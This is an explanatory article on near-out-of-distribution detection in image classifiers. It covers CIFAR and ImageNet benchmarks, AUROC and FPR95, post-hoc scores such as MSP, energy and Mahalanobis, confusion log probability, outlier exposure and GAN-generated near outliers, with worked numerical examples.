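# How outlier exposure and pretrained models affect near-out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

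## Near-out-of-distribution detection and how it is measured

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Out-of-distribution detection means identifying pictures that belong to none of them. A standard classifier has no output for that case. It gives every picture a probability for each class on the list, with the probabilities summing to 1, and returns the most probable class.

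A classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, learns the classes "bus" and "pickup truck" but not "automobile", which belongs to the sister dataset CIFAR-10. When it receives a CIFAR-10 automobile, it must still choose one of its 100 labels, and it can easily choose "pickup truck" with high confidence because the image contains wheels, a windscreen and a road. Classifiers can also confuse classes that look much less alike. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, plotted the embeddings of a small network trained on CIFAR-100. Embeddings are the vectors that a network computes for each image just before its final classification layer. In the two-dimensional projection, the automobiles overlapped with sunflowers and turtles, and the outlier score rated the automobiles as fairly ordinary.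 Similar errors occur when CIFAR-10 is the training set. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that a network trained on CIFAR-10, which includes automobiles and trucks, could not distinguish CIFAR-100's buses and pickup trucks from the classes it was trained on.

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it belongs to one of the classes the classifier was trained on, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of them. Near-OOD images resemble the ID classes in content and style, while far-OOD images clearly differ from them. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, an automobile is near-OOD and a photograph of a house number is far-OOD. Winkens and colleagues argue that most outliers in practice are near-OOD. A system that detects diseases in medical scans will often encounter a patient with an unusual combination of conditions,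 but rarely a completely broken sensor. Papers in the field name the ID dataset first, so "CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10" means that a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 has to identify CIFAR-10 images as outliers.

A new image can differ from the training images through semantic shift, where its class is new, or covariate shift, where the class stays the same and only the look of the image changes. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and the classifier should answer "dog". For a classifier trained on buses and trucks, an automobile is an outlier even when it is photographed in exactly the style of the training set. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines the two shifts using an image X and its class C. Covariate shift changes P(X) but not P(C|X), and semantic shift does the reverse. This definition of semantic shift is an idealisation,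 because adding automobiles to a stream of buses and trucks also changes the mix of images, but it describes a clean test, in which new classes are photographed in the same way as the training images.

Many popular tests change the style of the images along with their class. House numbers, for example, differ from CIFAR photographs in both, so a detector can succeed by reacting to style alone. The two CIFAR sets make a better pair. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark suite that ran 40 detection methods under common rules, point out that both sets come from the same larger collection of web images, so the style hardly changes between them. Wang and colleagues still criticize CIFAR because it has no explicit taxonomy to define how far apart two classes are. They prefer tests that use the class hierarchy of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

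Open-set recognition is a neighbouring field that has worked on nearly the same problem. In *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) write that the two fields differ mostly in test protocol. Open-set researchers train on some classes of a dataset and hold back the rest as unknowns, whereas OOD researchers usually take their outliers from a second dataset. An open-set test is therefore almost by definition a near-OOD test. Zhang and colleagues note that the weakness of such tests is their small scale, as when six CIFAR-10 classes are tested against the other four.

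### The datasets

Eight datasets recur in the experiments on near-OOD detection.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship, truck; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images | ID set, or near outliers for CIFAR-100 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 classes of animals, plants, household objects, vehicles and so on; 50,000 training and 10,000 test images | ID set, or near outliers for CIFAR-10 |
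| SVHN | Digits from street-view photographs of house numbers | Far outliers for both CIFAR sets |
| Tiny ImageNet | Small versions of images from 200 ImageNet classes | Near outliers for both CIFAR sets |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 classes, 1.2 million training images | ID set |
| ImageNet-21K | About 21,000 classes, roughly 14 million images | Pretraining; source of SSB-hard |
| SSB-hard | 49,000 images in 980 ImageNet-21K classes that ImageNet-1K lacks | Near outliers for ImageNet-1K |
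| NINCO | 5,879 images, curated by hand | Near outliers for ImageNet-1K |

CIFAR-100 has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, so a network sees 500 images per class instead of 5,000. CIFAR-100 is harder to learn, and a less certain classifier gives an out-of-distribution detector less useful information.

An outlier set can also contain images that are not outliers. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet because they overlapped with CIFAR. If those images had stayed in, a detector would have been penalised for correctly treating a picture of a frog, for example, as in-distribution.

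### AUROC and FPR95

A detector computes a score for each picture and compares it with a threshold. The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the classifier gives its top class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a baseline, and it is still used as one. The detector treats pictures with a high MSP as ID and those with a low MSP as outliers.

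Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector. If only one picture in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that flags nothing is 99% accurate. Most papers therefore report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the rate of correct detections against the rate of false ones as the threshold moves. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen outlier gets a more outlier-like score than a randomly chosen ID picture.

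Suppose four ID pictures get confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and three outliers get 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Pairing each ID picture with each outlier gives 12 pairs, and a pair is correctly ordered if the ID picture has the higher confidence. The ID pictures at 0.9 and 0.8 each have a higher confidence than all three outliers, the one at 0.6 has a higher confidence than two, and the one at 0.4 has a higher confidence than one. Nine of the 12 pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 75%. A detector that guesses scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%.

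AUROC is the same whether one treats the outliers or the ID images as the positive class. Hendrycks and Gimpel show this by noting that if S is the score of one group and E the score of the other, then P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), so negating every score and swapping the groups gives the same AUROC. They also offer a rough scale, which they call debatable and imprecise: 90 to 100% is excellent, 80 to 90% good, 70 to 80% fair, and 50 to 60% a fail.

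AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Papers therefore also report FPR95, the false-positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive group. Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on which group counts as positive, and papers differ on this. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, count ID pictures as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as ID when the detector accepts 95% of the ID pictures. Zhang and colleagues count outliers as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID pictures wrongly flagged as outliers when the detector flags 95% of the outliers.

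The seven pictures above show how much the two conventions can differ, even when the scores and the AUROC are the same. With groups this small, reaching 95% means including every picture in the group. To accept all four ID pictures, the threshold has to drop to 0.4, which also accepts the outliers at 0.7 and 0.5 and gives an FPR95 of 67%. To catch all three outliers, the detector has to flag everything at 0.7 or lower, including the ID pictures at 0.6 and 0.4, which gives an FPR95 of 50%. Comparing FPR95 figures from two papers therefore requires checking which convention each uses.

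Neither measure accounts for how rare outliers are in use. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 10% in the outlier-positive convention, which would be a rather good benchmark result. If it screens 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are outliers, it catches 95 of the outliers and raises 990 false alarms on ordinary pictures, about ten for each outlier caught.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

All the scores in this section are post-hoc, meaning they use a trained classifier without retraining it. Some use the classifier's final outputs, and the rest use the embedding.

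The final layer produces one number per class, the logit $f_k(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}},\qquad \mathrm{MSP}(x)=\max_k\,p(k\mid x)$$

Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes near-certainty in the probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top-class probability of 91%. The baseline still works most of the time because detection depends on how the probabilities rank, and ID images tend to get even higher ones.

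MSP also discards something. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the softmax retains only the differences between logits and loses their overall height. The maximum logit score, $\max_k f_k(x)$, keeps the height. So does the energy score of Liu and colleagues, which in its usual form is

$$E(x)=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x)}$$

Low energy marks an ID picture. Training pushes the energy of the training pictures down, which is why one can hope that unfamiliar pictures will sit higher. Taking the logarithm of the MSP formula shows how the scores relate:

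$$\log \mathrm{MSP}(x)=E(x)+\max_k f_k(x)$$

For an ID image, the first term on the right, the energy, tends to be low, and the second, the maximum logit, tends to be high. Each is informative alone, but they partly cancel when added. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 classifier gave an ID image a top probability of 1.0 and an SVHN house number 0.99, while the images' negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. By the equation, the maximum logits were about 11.19 and 7.10. When one class dominates, energy and maximum logit are practically the same score, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests on near outliers for CIFAR-100 they reached 80.91% and 81.05% AUROC.

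With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, Liu and colleagues found that using energy instead of MSP cut the average FPR95 over six outlier sets from 51.04% to 33.01%, but raised the average AUROC only slightly, from 90.90% to 91.88%. On two of the six sets, FPR95 improved while AUROC got worse. For a collection of textures, FPR95 fell from 59.28% to 52.79% and AUROC fell from 88.50% to 85.22%. For the SVHN house numbers, FPR95 fell from 48.49% to 35.59% and AUROC fell from 91.89% to 90.96%. The measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on a single point on the ROC curve, while AUROC depends on the whole curve, so a paper that reports only one of them can give a lopsided picture. All six outlier sets here are also far-OOD.

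*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) relates this work to ODIN, an earlier method that divides the logits by a large constant before applying the softmax. Later researchers concluded that ODIN works mainly because this division brings the score back towards the raw logits. Wang and colleagues tie the advantage of maximum logit and energy to the length of the embedding vector. Unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter embeddings and therefore lower logits, but the softmax hides this. In their own tests, replacing MSP with maximum logit gave small but consistent gains. The average AUROC rose from 93.41% to 94.38% with CIFAR-10 as the ID set, and from 88.90% to 90.32% on a set of open-set tests.

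### Scores from the embedding

The other approach ignores the class probabilities and uses how close the new picture's embedding is to the training embeddings. The nearest-neighbour score measures this directly as the distance from the new embedding to its k-th closest training embedding, for a chosen k. A large distance marks an outlier.

The Mahalanobis score summarises the training embeddings instead of storing them. One computes the mean embedding $\mu_c$ of each class and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that describes how widely embeddings scatter around their class mean in each direction. For a new picture with embedding z the score is

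$$\mathrm{score}(x)=-\min_c\ \tfrac12\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

A score near zero means the picture is close to some class. The inverse covariance scales the distance, so a step in a direction where training pictures hardly vary adds more distance than the same step in a direction where they vary a lot.

For example, suppose embeddings have two coordinates and two equally common classes have means (0, 0) and (4, 0). Both classes have covariance diag(1, 0.25), so the training pictures vary less along the second coordinate than along the first. A picture at (4.5, 0.5) and another at (4, 3) are both closer to the second class than to the first. If each class follows a normal distribution, the log-odds in favour of the second class are 4z₁ − 8, where z₁ is the first coordinate. The log-odds are 10 for the first picture and 8 for the second, so both top-class probabilities exceed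 0.999.

The Mahalanobis scores of the two pictures are far apart. The score for (4.5, 0.5) is −½(0.5²/1 + 0.5²/0.25) = −0.625, which is typical of its class. The score for (4, 3) is −½(0 + 3²/0.25) = −18. This second picture lies six standard deviations from the mean of its nearest class along the second coordinate, which does not affect the class probabilities. Maximum logit and energy would not help much here either, because the simplest linear classifier that produces these probabilities has logits 0 and 4z₁ − 8, which do not depend on the second coordinate.

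Much of the difficulty of near-OOD detection arises because the network may not compute the features that distinguish an outlier. The example assumes that it computed the second coordinate, but the two classes differ only in the first, so a network that learns only to tell them apart does not need the second. Winkens and colleagues make this point with a toy problem of the same form. If the network drops the second coordinate, the two pictures land at 4.5 and 4, their Mahalanobis scores become −0.125 and 0, and the outlier now looks like the more typical of the two. No post-hoc score can correct this, because the information needed to identify the outlier is missing from the embedding.

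This may partly explain why results for the Mahalanobis score vary so much. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, Winkens and colleagues list it at 77.5% AUROC, slightly ahead of MSP at 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues, using a different network and adding Tiny ImageNet to the outliers, get 58.69% for Mahalanobis and 80.27% for MSP. The higher Mahalanobis figure comes from a version that its developers tuned on labelled outliers. Zhang and colleagues also tune on outliers, but from classes that do not appear in the test.

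### Measuring nearness

Zhang and colleagues formally define one distribution as OOD with respect to another if practically all of its probability lies in a region to which the other assigns zero probability. The distributions are over images together with their labels, so an automobile is OOD for CIFAR-100 however much it looks like a pickup truck. This definition is all or nothing, but researchers have proposed several ways to measure degrees of being OOD, which do not always agree.

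One way to decide whether a dataset is near or far is by meaning, as Zhang and colleagues do for the CIFAR sets. They count CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near to one another because all three show specific objects, and they count digits, textures and scenery as far. This judgement is hard to make precise. CIFAR-100 has classes for mountains, forests and seas, so it is not obvious that scenery is far from it, even after Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 scene images whose content overlapped with the ID classes.

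Winkens and colleagues wanted a number, and they proposed the confusion log probability, or CLP. The recipe is to pool the training images of the ID set and the outlier set, pool their class lists as well, and train several classifiers on the lot. These classifiers, unlike the one under test, have seen labelled examples of the outlier classes. Then one shows them fresh outlier images and records how much probability they still put on ID classes. With N classifiers, the average probability that image x belongs to class k is

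$$c_k(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}p^{j}(\hat y=k\mid x)$$

and the CLP of a set of outlier images D is the logarithm of the total probability on ID classes, averaged over the images:

$$\mathrm{CLP}(D)=\log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{k\in \mathrm{ID}}c_k(x)\right)$$

A CLP close to 0 means that even classifiers trained on the outlier classes mistake the outliers for ID images. A very negative CLP means that they almost never do. Winkens and colleagues used five ResNet-34 networks and computed the CLP separately for each outlier class. If their logarithms are natural, the ranges correspond to the following probabilities.

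| Pair | CLP, farthest to nearest class | Average probability on ID classes | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 1.1% to 7.4% | 77.1% | 77.5% |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 0.06% to 45% | 86.4% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.0006% to 0.05% | 89.9% | 99.1% |

The two CIFAR pairings differ a lot because the formula uses only outlier images and sums only over ID classes. When CIFAR-10 supplies the outliers, all ten classes are moderately near to something in CIFAR-100. When CIFAR-100 supplies them, the hundred classes range from oranges and oak trees, which resemble nothing in CIFAR-10, through leopards, which resemble its cats and dogs, to buses and pickup trucks. A single AUROC for that pair therefore averages over classes that differ widely in difficulty. On one of the near classes, a network with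 ordinary training did worse than chance, meaning it tended to rate the outliers as more typical than real ID images.

The first row of the table suggests that the images contain enough information to separate the two datasets, and that the CIFAR-100 classifier either has not learned it or does not use it. Classifiers trained on labelled examples of CIFAR-10's classes put at most about 7% of their probability on the wrong dataset, while the MSP detector, which has had no such examples, misorders 23% of pairs. These percentages measure different quantities, so the difference between them is not meaningful.

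CLP does not always match similarity in meaning. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) reports class-wise CLP values for a classifier of handwritten digits. They range from −7.26 to −7.15 against pictures of clothing and from −7.29 to −6.88 against handwritten Japanese characters. The characters are surely closer in meaning to the digits than clothing is, yet the two ranges overlap, and in both cases the probability of confusion is around a tenth of a percent. CLP requires labelled outliers in advance, so it can be used to grade a benchmark but not to detect outliers in a deployed system. Its value also depends on the classifiers used to compute it, and the same two datasets would measure as farther apart with better networks.

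The remaining option is to define near outliers as those that are hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues do this for ImageNet-1K because its thousand classes are so varied that they found it hard to tell from the labels which outliers would be near and which far. Based on how detectors performed on each candidate outlier set, they put SSB-hard and NINCO in the near group, and iNaturalist (photographs of wild species), a set of textures and OpenImage-O (a varied collection of web photographs) in the far group. They then observe that AUROC is often much lower on the near group, and take this to mean that the two groups differ in difficulty.

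That observation is partly circular. If researchers label outlier sets "near" because detectors do badly on them, detectors will do worse on near outliers whatever the images show. The result is then not evidence that resemblance to in-distribution images makes outliers harder to detect, which is the claim that makes near-OOD detection interesting. The labels also reflect the weaknesses of the detectors available at the time, so a later method with different weaknesses may do better on these sets than it would on near outliers chosen by resemblance.

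The circularity is only partial, because there is some independent reason to call each of the two sets near. Wang and colleagues use the benchmark that SSB-hard comes from because it is based on ImageNet's class hierarchy, and people picked NINCO's images by hand. The size of the gap between near and far results is also informative, even if its direction is not. With a standard ResNet-50 network, MSP gets 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group. ASH, which deletes a large share of the network's late activations before scoring, gets 78.17% and 95.74%. ASH therefore improves on MSP by more than ten points on far outliers but by only about two on near ones. How the near group got its name also doesn't affect comparisons between methods within that group.

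In the CIFAR-100 results, outliers are classed as near or far by meaning, before difficulty is measured. MSP gets 80.27% on the near outliers and 77.76% on the far ones, so it does worse on the supposedly easier group. The Mahalanobis score follows the usual pattern, with 58.69% near and 69.39% far. Sorting by difficulty would therefore have produced opposite labels for the two detectors. For the CIFAR pairs, at least, resemblance is defined independently of the detection results, which is a good reason to take results on them seriously despite the tiny images.

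### The gap in 2021

Performance on far outliers proved a poor predictor of performance on near ones. Winkens and colleagues report results for a method that uses Gram matrices to check correlations among a network's internal features. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN it reached 99.5% AUROC, matching the best result in their comparison. On CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 it reached 67.9%, the worst result and nine points below plain MSP. Texture and style features are probably enough to reject a house number but of little use in separating an automobile from a pickup truck.

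Fort and colleagues reported that several methods at the time came close to 99% on CIFAR-100 vs SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. That figure holds for SVHN and for particular set-ups, so it does not show that far-OOD detection was solved. Fort and colleagues cite the Gram-matrix method for it, but when Zhang and colleagues later ran that method on CIFAR-100 with their own network, it averaged 73.36% over four far outlier sets.

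The best published figure on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10 was around 85%, from a hybrid model that trains a classifier together with a separate network that estimates how probable each embedding is. Simpler methods mostly stayed below 80%. The best detectors misordered about one pair in a hundred when the outlier was a house number, and about fifteen in a hundred when it was a CIFAR-10 object such as an automobile.

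## Outlier exposure with a large set of unrelated images

All the scores in the previous section come from classifiers trained without outliers. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) took the more direct approach of including outliers in training. They used a large set of images from outside the ID classes, called auxiliary outliers, and trained the classifier to assign roughly equal probabilities to every class for these images. The test outliers came from other datasets. They hoped that training a network to make uncertain predictions on many kinds of unfamiliar images would also make its predictions uncertain on kinds that were not in the training data.

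Outlier exposure worked very well on average but did almost nothing on CIFAR-100 vs CIFAR-10, where the outliers are close to the training data. The networks and auxiliary data from 2018 are no longer used, but this gap is why the old results are worth examining in detail.

### The loss

The training objective has two terms. The first is the usual cross-entropy on ID images, which is small when the classifier gives the true class a high probability. The second applies to auxiliary outliers x′ and is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U over the K classes and the classifier's prediction p:

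$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathrm{ID}}\big[-\log p(y\mid x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mathrm{aux}}\big[H(U;p)\big],\qquad H(U;p)=-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p(k\mid x')$$

Suppose there are four classes and the classifier predicts (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) for an outlier. The outlier term is −¼(ln 0.97 + 3 ln 0.01), or about 3.46. Nearly all of this comes from the three small probabilities, since ln 0.01 is about −4.6 and ln 0.97 is close to zero. If the classifier predicts 0.25 for each class, the term reaches its minimum of ln 4, about 1.39. If the uniform distribution U and the prediction p were swapped, the cross-entropy would equal ln 4 for every prediction, and the classifier would learn nothing from it.

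In terms of the logits $f_k$, the outlier term is

$$H(U;p)=\log\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{f_i(x')}-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}f_i(x')$$

and its slope with respect to the k-th logit is $p_k-1/K$. In the example the slope is 0.72 for the leading class and −0.24 for each of the others. A training step therefore lowers the leading logit and raises the other three, and the pressure stops only when all four are equal.

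The constant λ sets the weight of the outlier term in the loss. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images, so the confident prediction above adds 1.73 to the loss and the uniform one adds 0.69. They chose λ so that classification accuracy barely fell, and they tuned it on artificial outliers such as uniform noise, ID images with shuffled patches, and blends of two ID images. They did not use the test sets to choose λ, although two of those sets were other kinds of random noise.

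For both CIFAR sets, the classifier was a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with relatively few layers and many channels in each. It trained for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) on ID images alone, then for another ten with the outlier term added. The auxiliary outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32×32 pictures scraped from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. Their experiments often used about 1% of the collection, and reducing the outlier set to 50,000 images made a negligible difference. At test time, the detector still used plain MSP.

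Adding outliers only at the end of training saved time but worked less well than using them from the start. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had an error rate of 5.16% and an average FPR95 of 34.94%, with outliers as the positive group. After ten epochs of fine-tuning with outliers, the error rate was 5.27% and the FPR95 was 9.50%. A network trained with outliers from the start had an error rate of 4.26% and an FPR95 of 6.15%, so it also classified ordinary CIFAR-10 images better.

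### Averages and near outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues tested each of the four classifiers below on eight outlier sets. One of the eight sets for each classifier is near-OOD, at least by origin or subject. Places365 is a dataset of scene photographs in 365 categories, and Places69 contains 69 further scene categories. The near-OOD set for Tiny ImageNet consists of the 800 ImageNet-1K classes that Tiny ImageNet leaves out. The figures are AUROC in percent, averaged over ten runs, first for MSP alone and then for MSP after outlier exposure (OE).

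| ID set | Mean of eight sets, MSP | Mean, with OE | Near outliers | Near, MSP | Near, with OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3 | 97.8 | CIFAR-100 | 87.9 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.1 | 87.9 | CIFAR-10 | 75.4 | 75.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9 | 92.2 | Other ImageNet-1K classes | 72.8 | 97.9 |
| Places365 | 66.5 | 90.6 | Places69 | 61.5 | 63.1 |

The means rise by 8.5 to 27 points. Two of the near rows hardly move.

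For the CIFAR-100 classifier, detection improved by at least 11 points on every outlier set other than CIFAR-10. Three of those sets are Gaussian noise, random black-and-white-style pixel noise and computer-generated blobs, which inflate the mean somewhat. The average for the four sets of real far outliers (textures, house numbers and two collections of scenes) still rose from 72.5% to 85.4%. Outlier exposure took CIFAR-10 images from the second-easiest of the eight sets to reject to the hardest, nearly eight points behind the next.

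The paper's other measures also changed little on this pair. FPR95 improved from 64.9% to 62.1%, but the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which accounts for how rare outliers are, worsened slightly from 34.3% to 32.6%. The tests used one outlier for every five ID images, so a detector that guesses would have an AUPR of about 17%.

A different score would probably not have improved the result much. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a network trained with outlier exposure detects outliers better when images are scored with H(U; p) itself, because it uses every class probability, not only the largest. The change raised the mean for Tiny ImageNet from 92.2% to 95.5%, but for CIFAR-100 only from 87.9% to 88.5%.

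### Possible reasons for the uneven gains

Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain why the near rows differ so much, and what follows is conjecture.

The two CIFAR rows may differ largely because, as the CLP ranges suggested, CIFAR-100 includes classes far from anything in CIFAR-10, while all ten CIFAR-10 classes are fairly near to something in CIFAR-100. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* groups CIFAR-100's classes into twenty superclasses of five. CIFAR-10 contains only vehicles and non-human animals, and nine of the superclasses (45 classes), including flowers, trees, furniture and people, are neither. If those 45 classes had started at the overall AUROC of 87.9% and risen to 100%, while the other 55 did not change, the overall AUROC would have risen to 93.3%, the observed figure. But those 45 classes presumably started above the average and had less room to rise, in which case some of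 the nearer classes must have improved too.

A second possibility is that the auxiliary images are too unlike the near-outliers. 80 Million Tiny Images is very broad, and a random picture from it will usually look nothing like a pickup truck. A network can satisfy the outlier term on most of these pictures with coarse cues, which are enough to detect house numbers and scenes but not to separate an automobile from a pickup truck.

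The collection also appears to have contained pictures of the ID classes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the images that were in CIFAR, but the CIFAR sets are themselves labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, and other pictures of the same kinds of object could easily have remained. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich later released a cleaned subset on their *Outlier Exposure* code page without images belonging to CIFAR classes, which would have been unnecessary if the collection had contained none. A CIFAR-100 classifier would then have received contradictory training, because the first term of the loss rewards confidence on pickup trucks and the second penalises it whenever a pickup truck appears among the outliers. CIFAR-100 would probably have more of these conflicts than CIFAR-10 because it has more classes.

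These leftover pictures also raise a doubt about the good results. If the auxiliary set contained oranges and oak trees, the CIFAR-10 classifier was trained on images from some of CIFAR-100's classes. The 2018 experiments ensured that the auxiliary and test sets shared no images, which is a weaker condition than sharing no classes.

For Places365, Hendrycks and colleagues took the auxiliary outliers from ImageNet-22K, which has about 22,000 classes, after removing the ImageNet-1K images. The remaining images mostly show objects, whereas Places365 consists of scenes, so the easiest thing for the network to learn is that objects are outliers and scenes are not. This would help with ImageNet-1K outliers, where AUROC rose from 63.0% to 86.5%, but not with Places69, which contains only scenes, and the results fit this explanation well.

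The jump to 97.9% for Tiny ImageNet is harder to interpret. ImageNet-22K has many close relatives of the test classes, and the network may have learned the boundaries of its 200 classes from them. But ImageNet-22K also has close relatives of the 200 ID classes. Differences in cropping could also explain the jump. The creators of Tiny ImageNet cropped each picture tightly around its object, using hand-drawn boxes, and Hendrycks and colleagues did the same for the test outliers only "when possible". If the auxiliary images were cropped less tightly, the network could have learned to recognise loose cropping, which some of the test outliers would have shared. After outlier exposure, this classifier scored at least 97.9% on every photographic outlier set but only 76.5% on Gaussian noise. We would expect this gap if the classifier relied on some aspect of how the photographs were prepared, but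 it doesn't rule out the first explanation.

Outlier exposure's success on Tiny ImageNet's 64×64 images also did not carry over to full-sized ones. *Natural Adversarial Examples Supplementary Materials* omits outlier exposure from its comparison because the method's inventors could not get it to work on ImageNet-1K at 224×224 pixels.

### Which auxiliary outliers help most

Hendrycks and colleagues argued that a large and varied set of real images was enough to serve as auxiliary outliers, and they tried several alternatives. Before 2018, researchers had mostly assumed that these outliers needed to be synthetic or chosen to lie close to the in-distribution images.

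The crudest way to create outliers was to add noise to in-distribution images. The classifier quickly memorised what the noise looked like but got no better at detecting other kinds of outliers.

A more serious alternative was an earlier method by Kimin Lee and colleagues, which uses a generative adversarial network (GAN). In a GAN, a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. Lee's version trains the generator to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary and trains the classifier to give low-confidence predictions on them. With CIFAR-10 as the ID set, the GAN raised the mean AUROC from 88.1% to 89.6%, and fine-tuning the same network on real outliers then raised it to 97.2%. With CIFAR-100, the figures were 67.2%, 69.3% and 77.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues used one network for all kinds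 of test outlier, which is harder but more realistic than tuning a separate network for each kind, as Lee and colleagues had done.

Variety seems to matter more than the number of images. Hendrycks and colleagues exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured its average AUPR, which was 78.5% with ten classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50. Adding classes beyond 30 barely helped. More classes would normally also mean more images, and the paper does not mention holding the total fixed, so this experiment alone cannot separate the effect of variety from that of image count. A better comparison is between two auxiliary sets of about the same size. Using CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection over the baseline, whereas 50,000 images from the much more varied 80 Million Tiny Images had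 been almost as good as using far more of them.

That finding is about outliers in general, so it doesn't rule out that training on CIFAR-10 images helps a classifier learn to reject CIFAR-10 images. The later few-shot experiments tested this.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) tested the size and variety of the auxiliary data separately on CIFAR-100. One set of tests kept all 1,000 categories while reducing the number of images, and another kept the number of images at 10% of the full set while reducing the number of categories. The paper proposes diverseMix, which generates extra outliers to increase variety, and reports that it beat earlier methods at every level of both sets of tests. It also finds that a rival mixing method, MixOE, helped to some extent on far outliers but made poor use of the auxiliary data on near ones, much as plain outlier exposure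 had in 2018. *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) similarly argues that a limited auxiliary set cannot represent the whole region where ID images border on outliers, and it extrapolates from the available outliers to cover more of that region.

Auxiliary outliers do not have to resemble the test outliers, but they may work better when they resemble the ID data. Exposing a house-number classifier to ordinary photographs made it better at rejecting icons and emojis, raising AUROC from 96.4% to 99.8%. In experiments on text classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues got much better detection after preprocessing the auxiliary text to look more like the ID text. Without this step, the network could satisfy the outlier term by finding some superficial difference between the two sources, without learning anything more generally useful.

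Hendrycks and colleagues tried to concentrate training on close outliers with online hard example mining, which gives more weight to the outliers that the classifier currently gets most wrong. Detection improved on the hardest test outliers but became slightly worse on noise. *DOS* (2023), a paper on sampling auxiliary outliers, notes that selecting outliers only by the classifier's uncertainty about them can favor certain classes or domains and miss the rest of the auxiliary set.

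### Generated near outliers

Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, took the case for closeness further by generating near outliers from the ID set itself. They count an image as near-OOD if it looks like the ID images but shows none of their classes, and they built both conditions into the training of a GAN. Its generator G turns random numbers z into images and minimises

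$$\mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]+\lambda_p\,\mathbb{E}_{x,z}[\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,G(z))]-\lambda_s\,\mathbb{E}_z[\mathrm{MI}(G(z))]$$

The first term is the ordinary GAN loss, where D is the discriminator's estimated probability that an image is real. The second term keeps the generated images visually close to ID images x, because LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing the activations they produce inside a pretrained network. MI (mutual information) measures how much a group of classifiers trained on the ID set disagree. It is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions.

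Suppose two classifiers each assign probabilities to two classes. If both output (0.5, 0.5), the entropy is ln 2 before and after averaging, so MI is zero. If one outputs (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), each output has zero entropy but their average has entropy ln 2, so MI is ln 2, or about 0.69. The third term therefore rewards images on which the classifiers disagree, which Mukhoti and colleagues take as a sign that the image belongs to no known class. For CIFAR-100, they used six classifiers with different architectures and kept only images with an MI between 0.4 and 0.8. Images below that range might show an ID class, and images above it tended not to resemble CIFAR-100.

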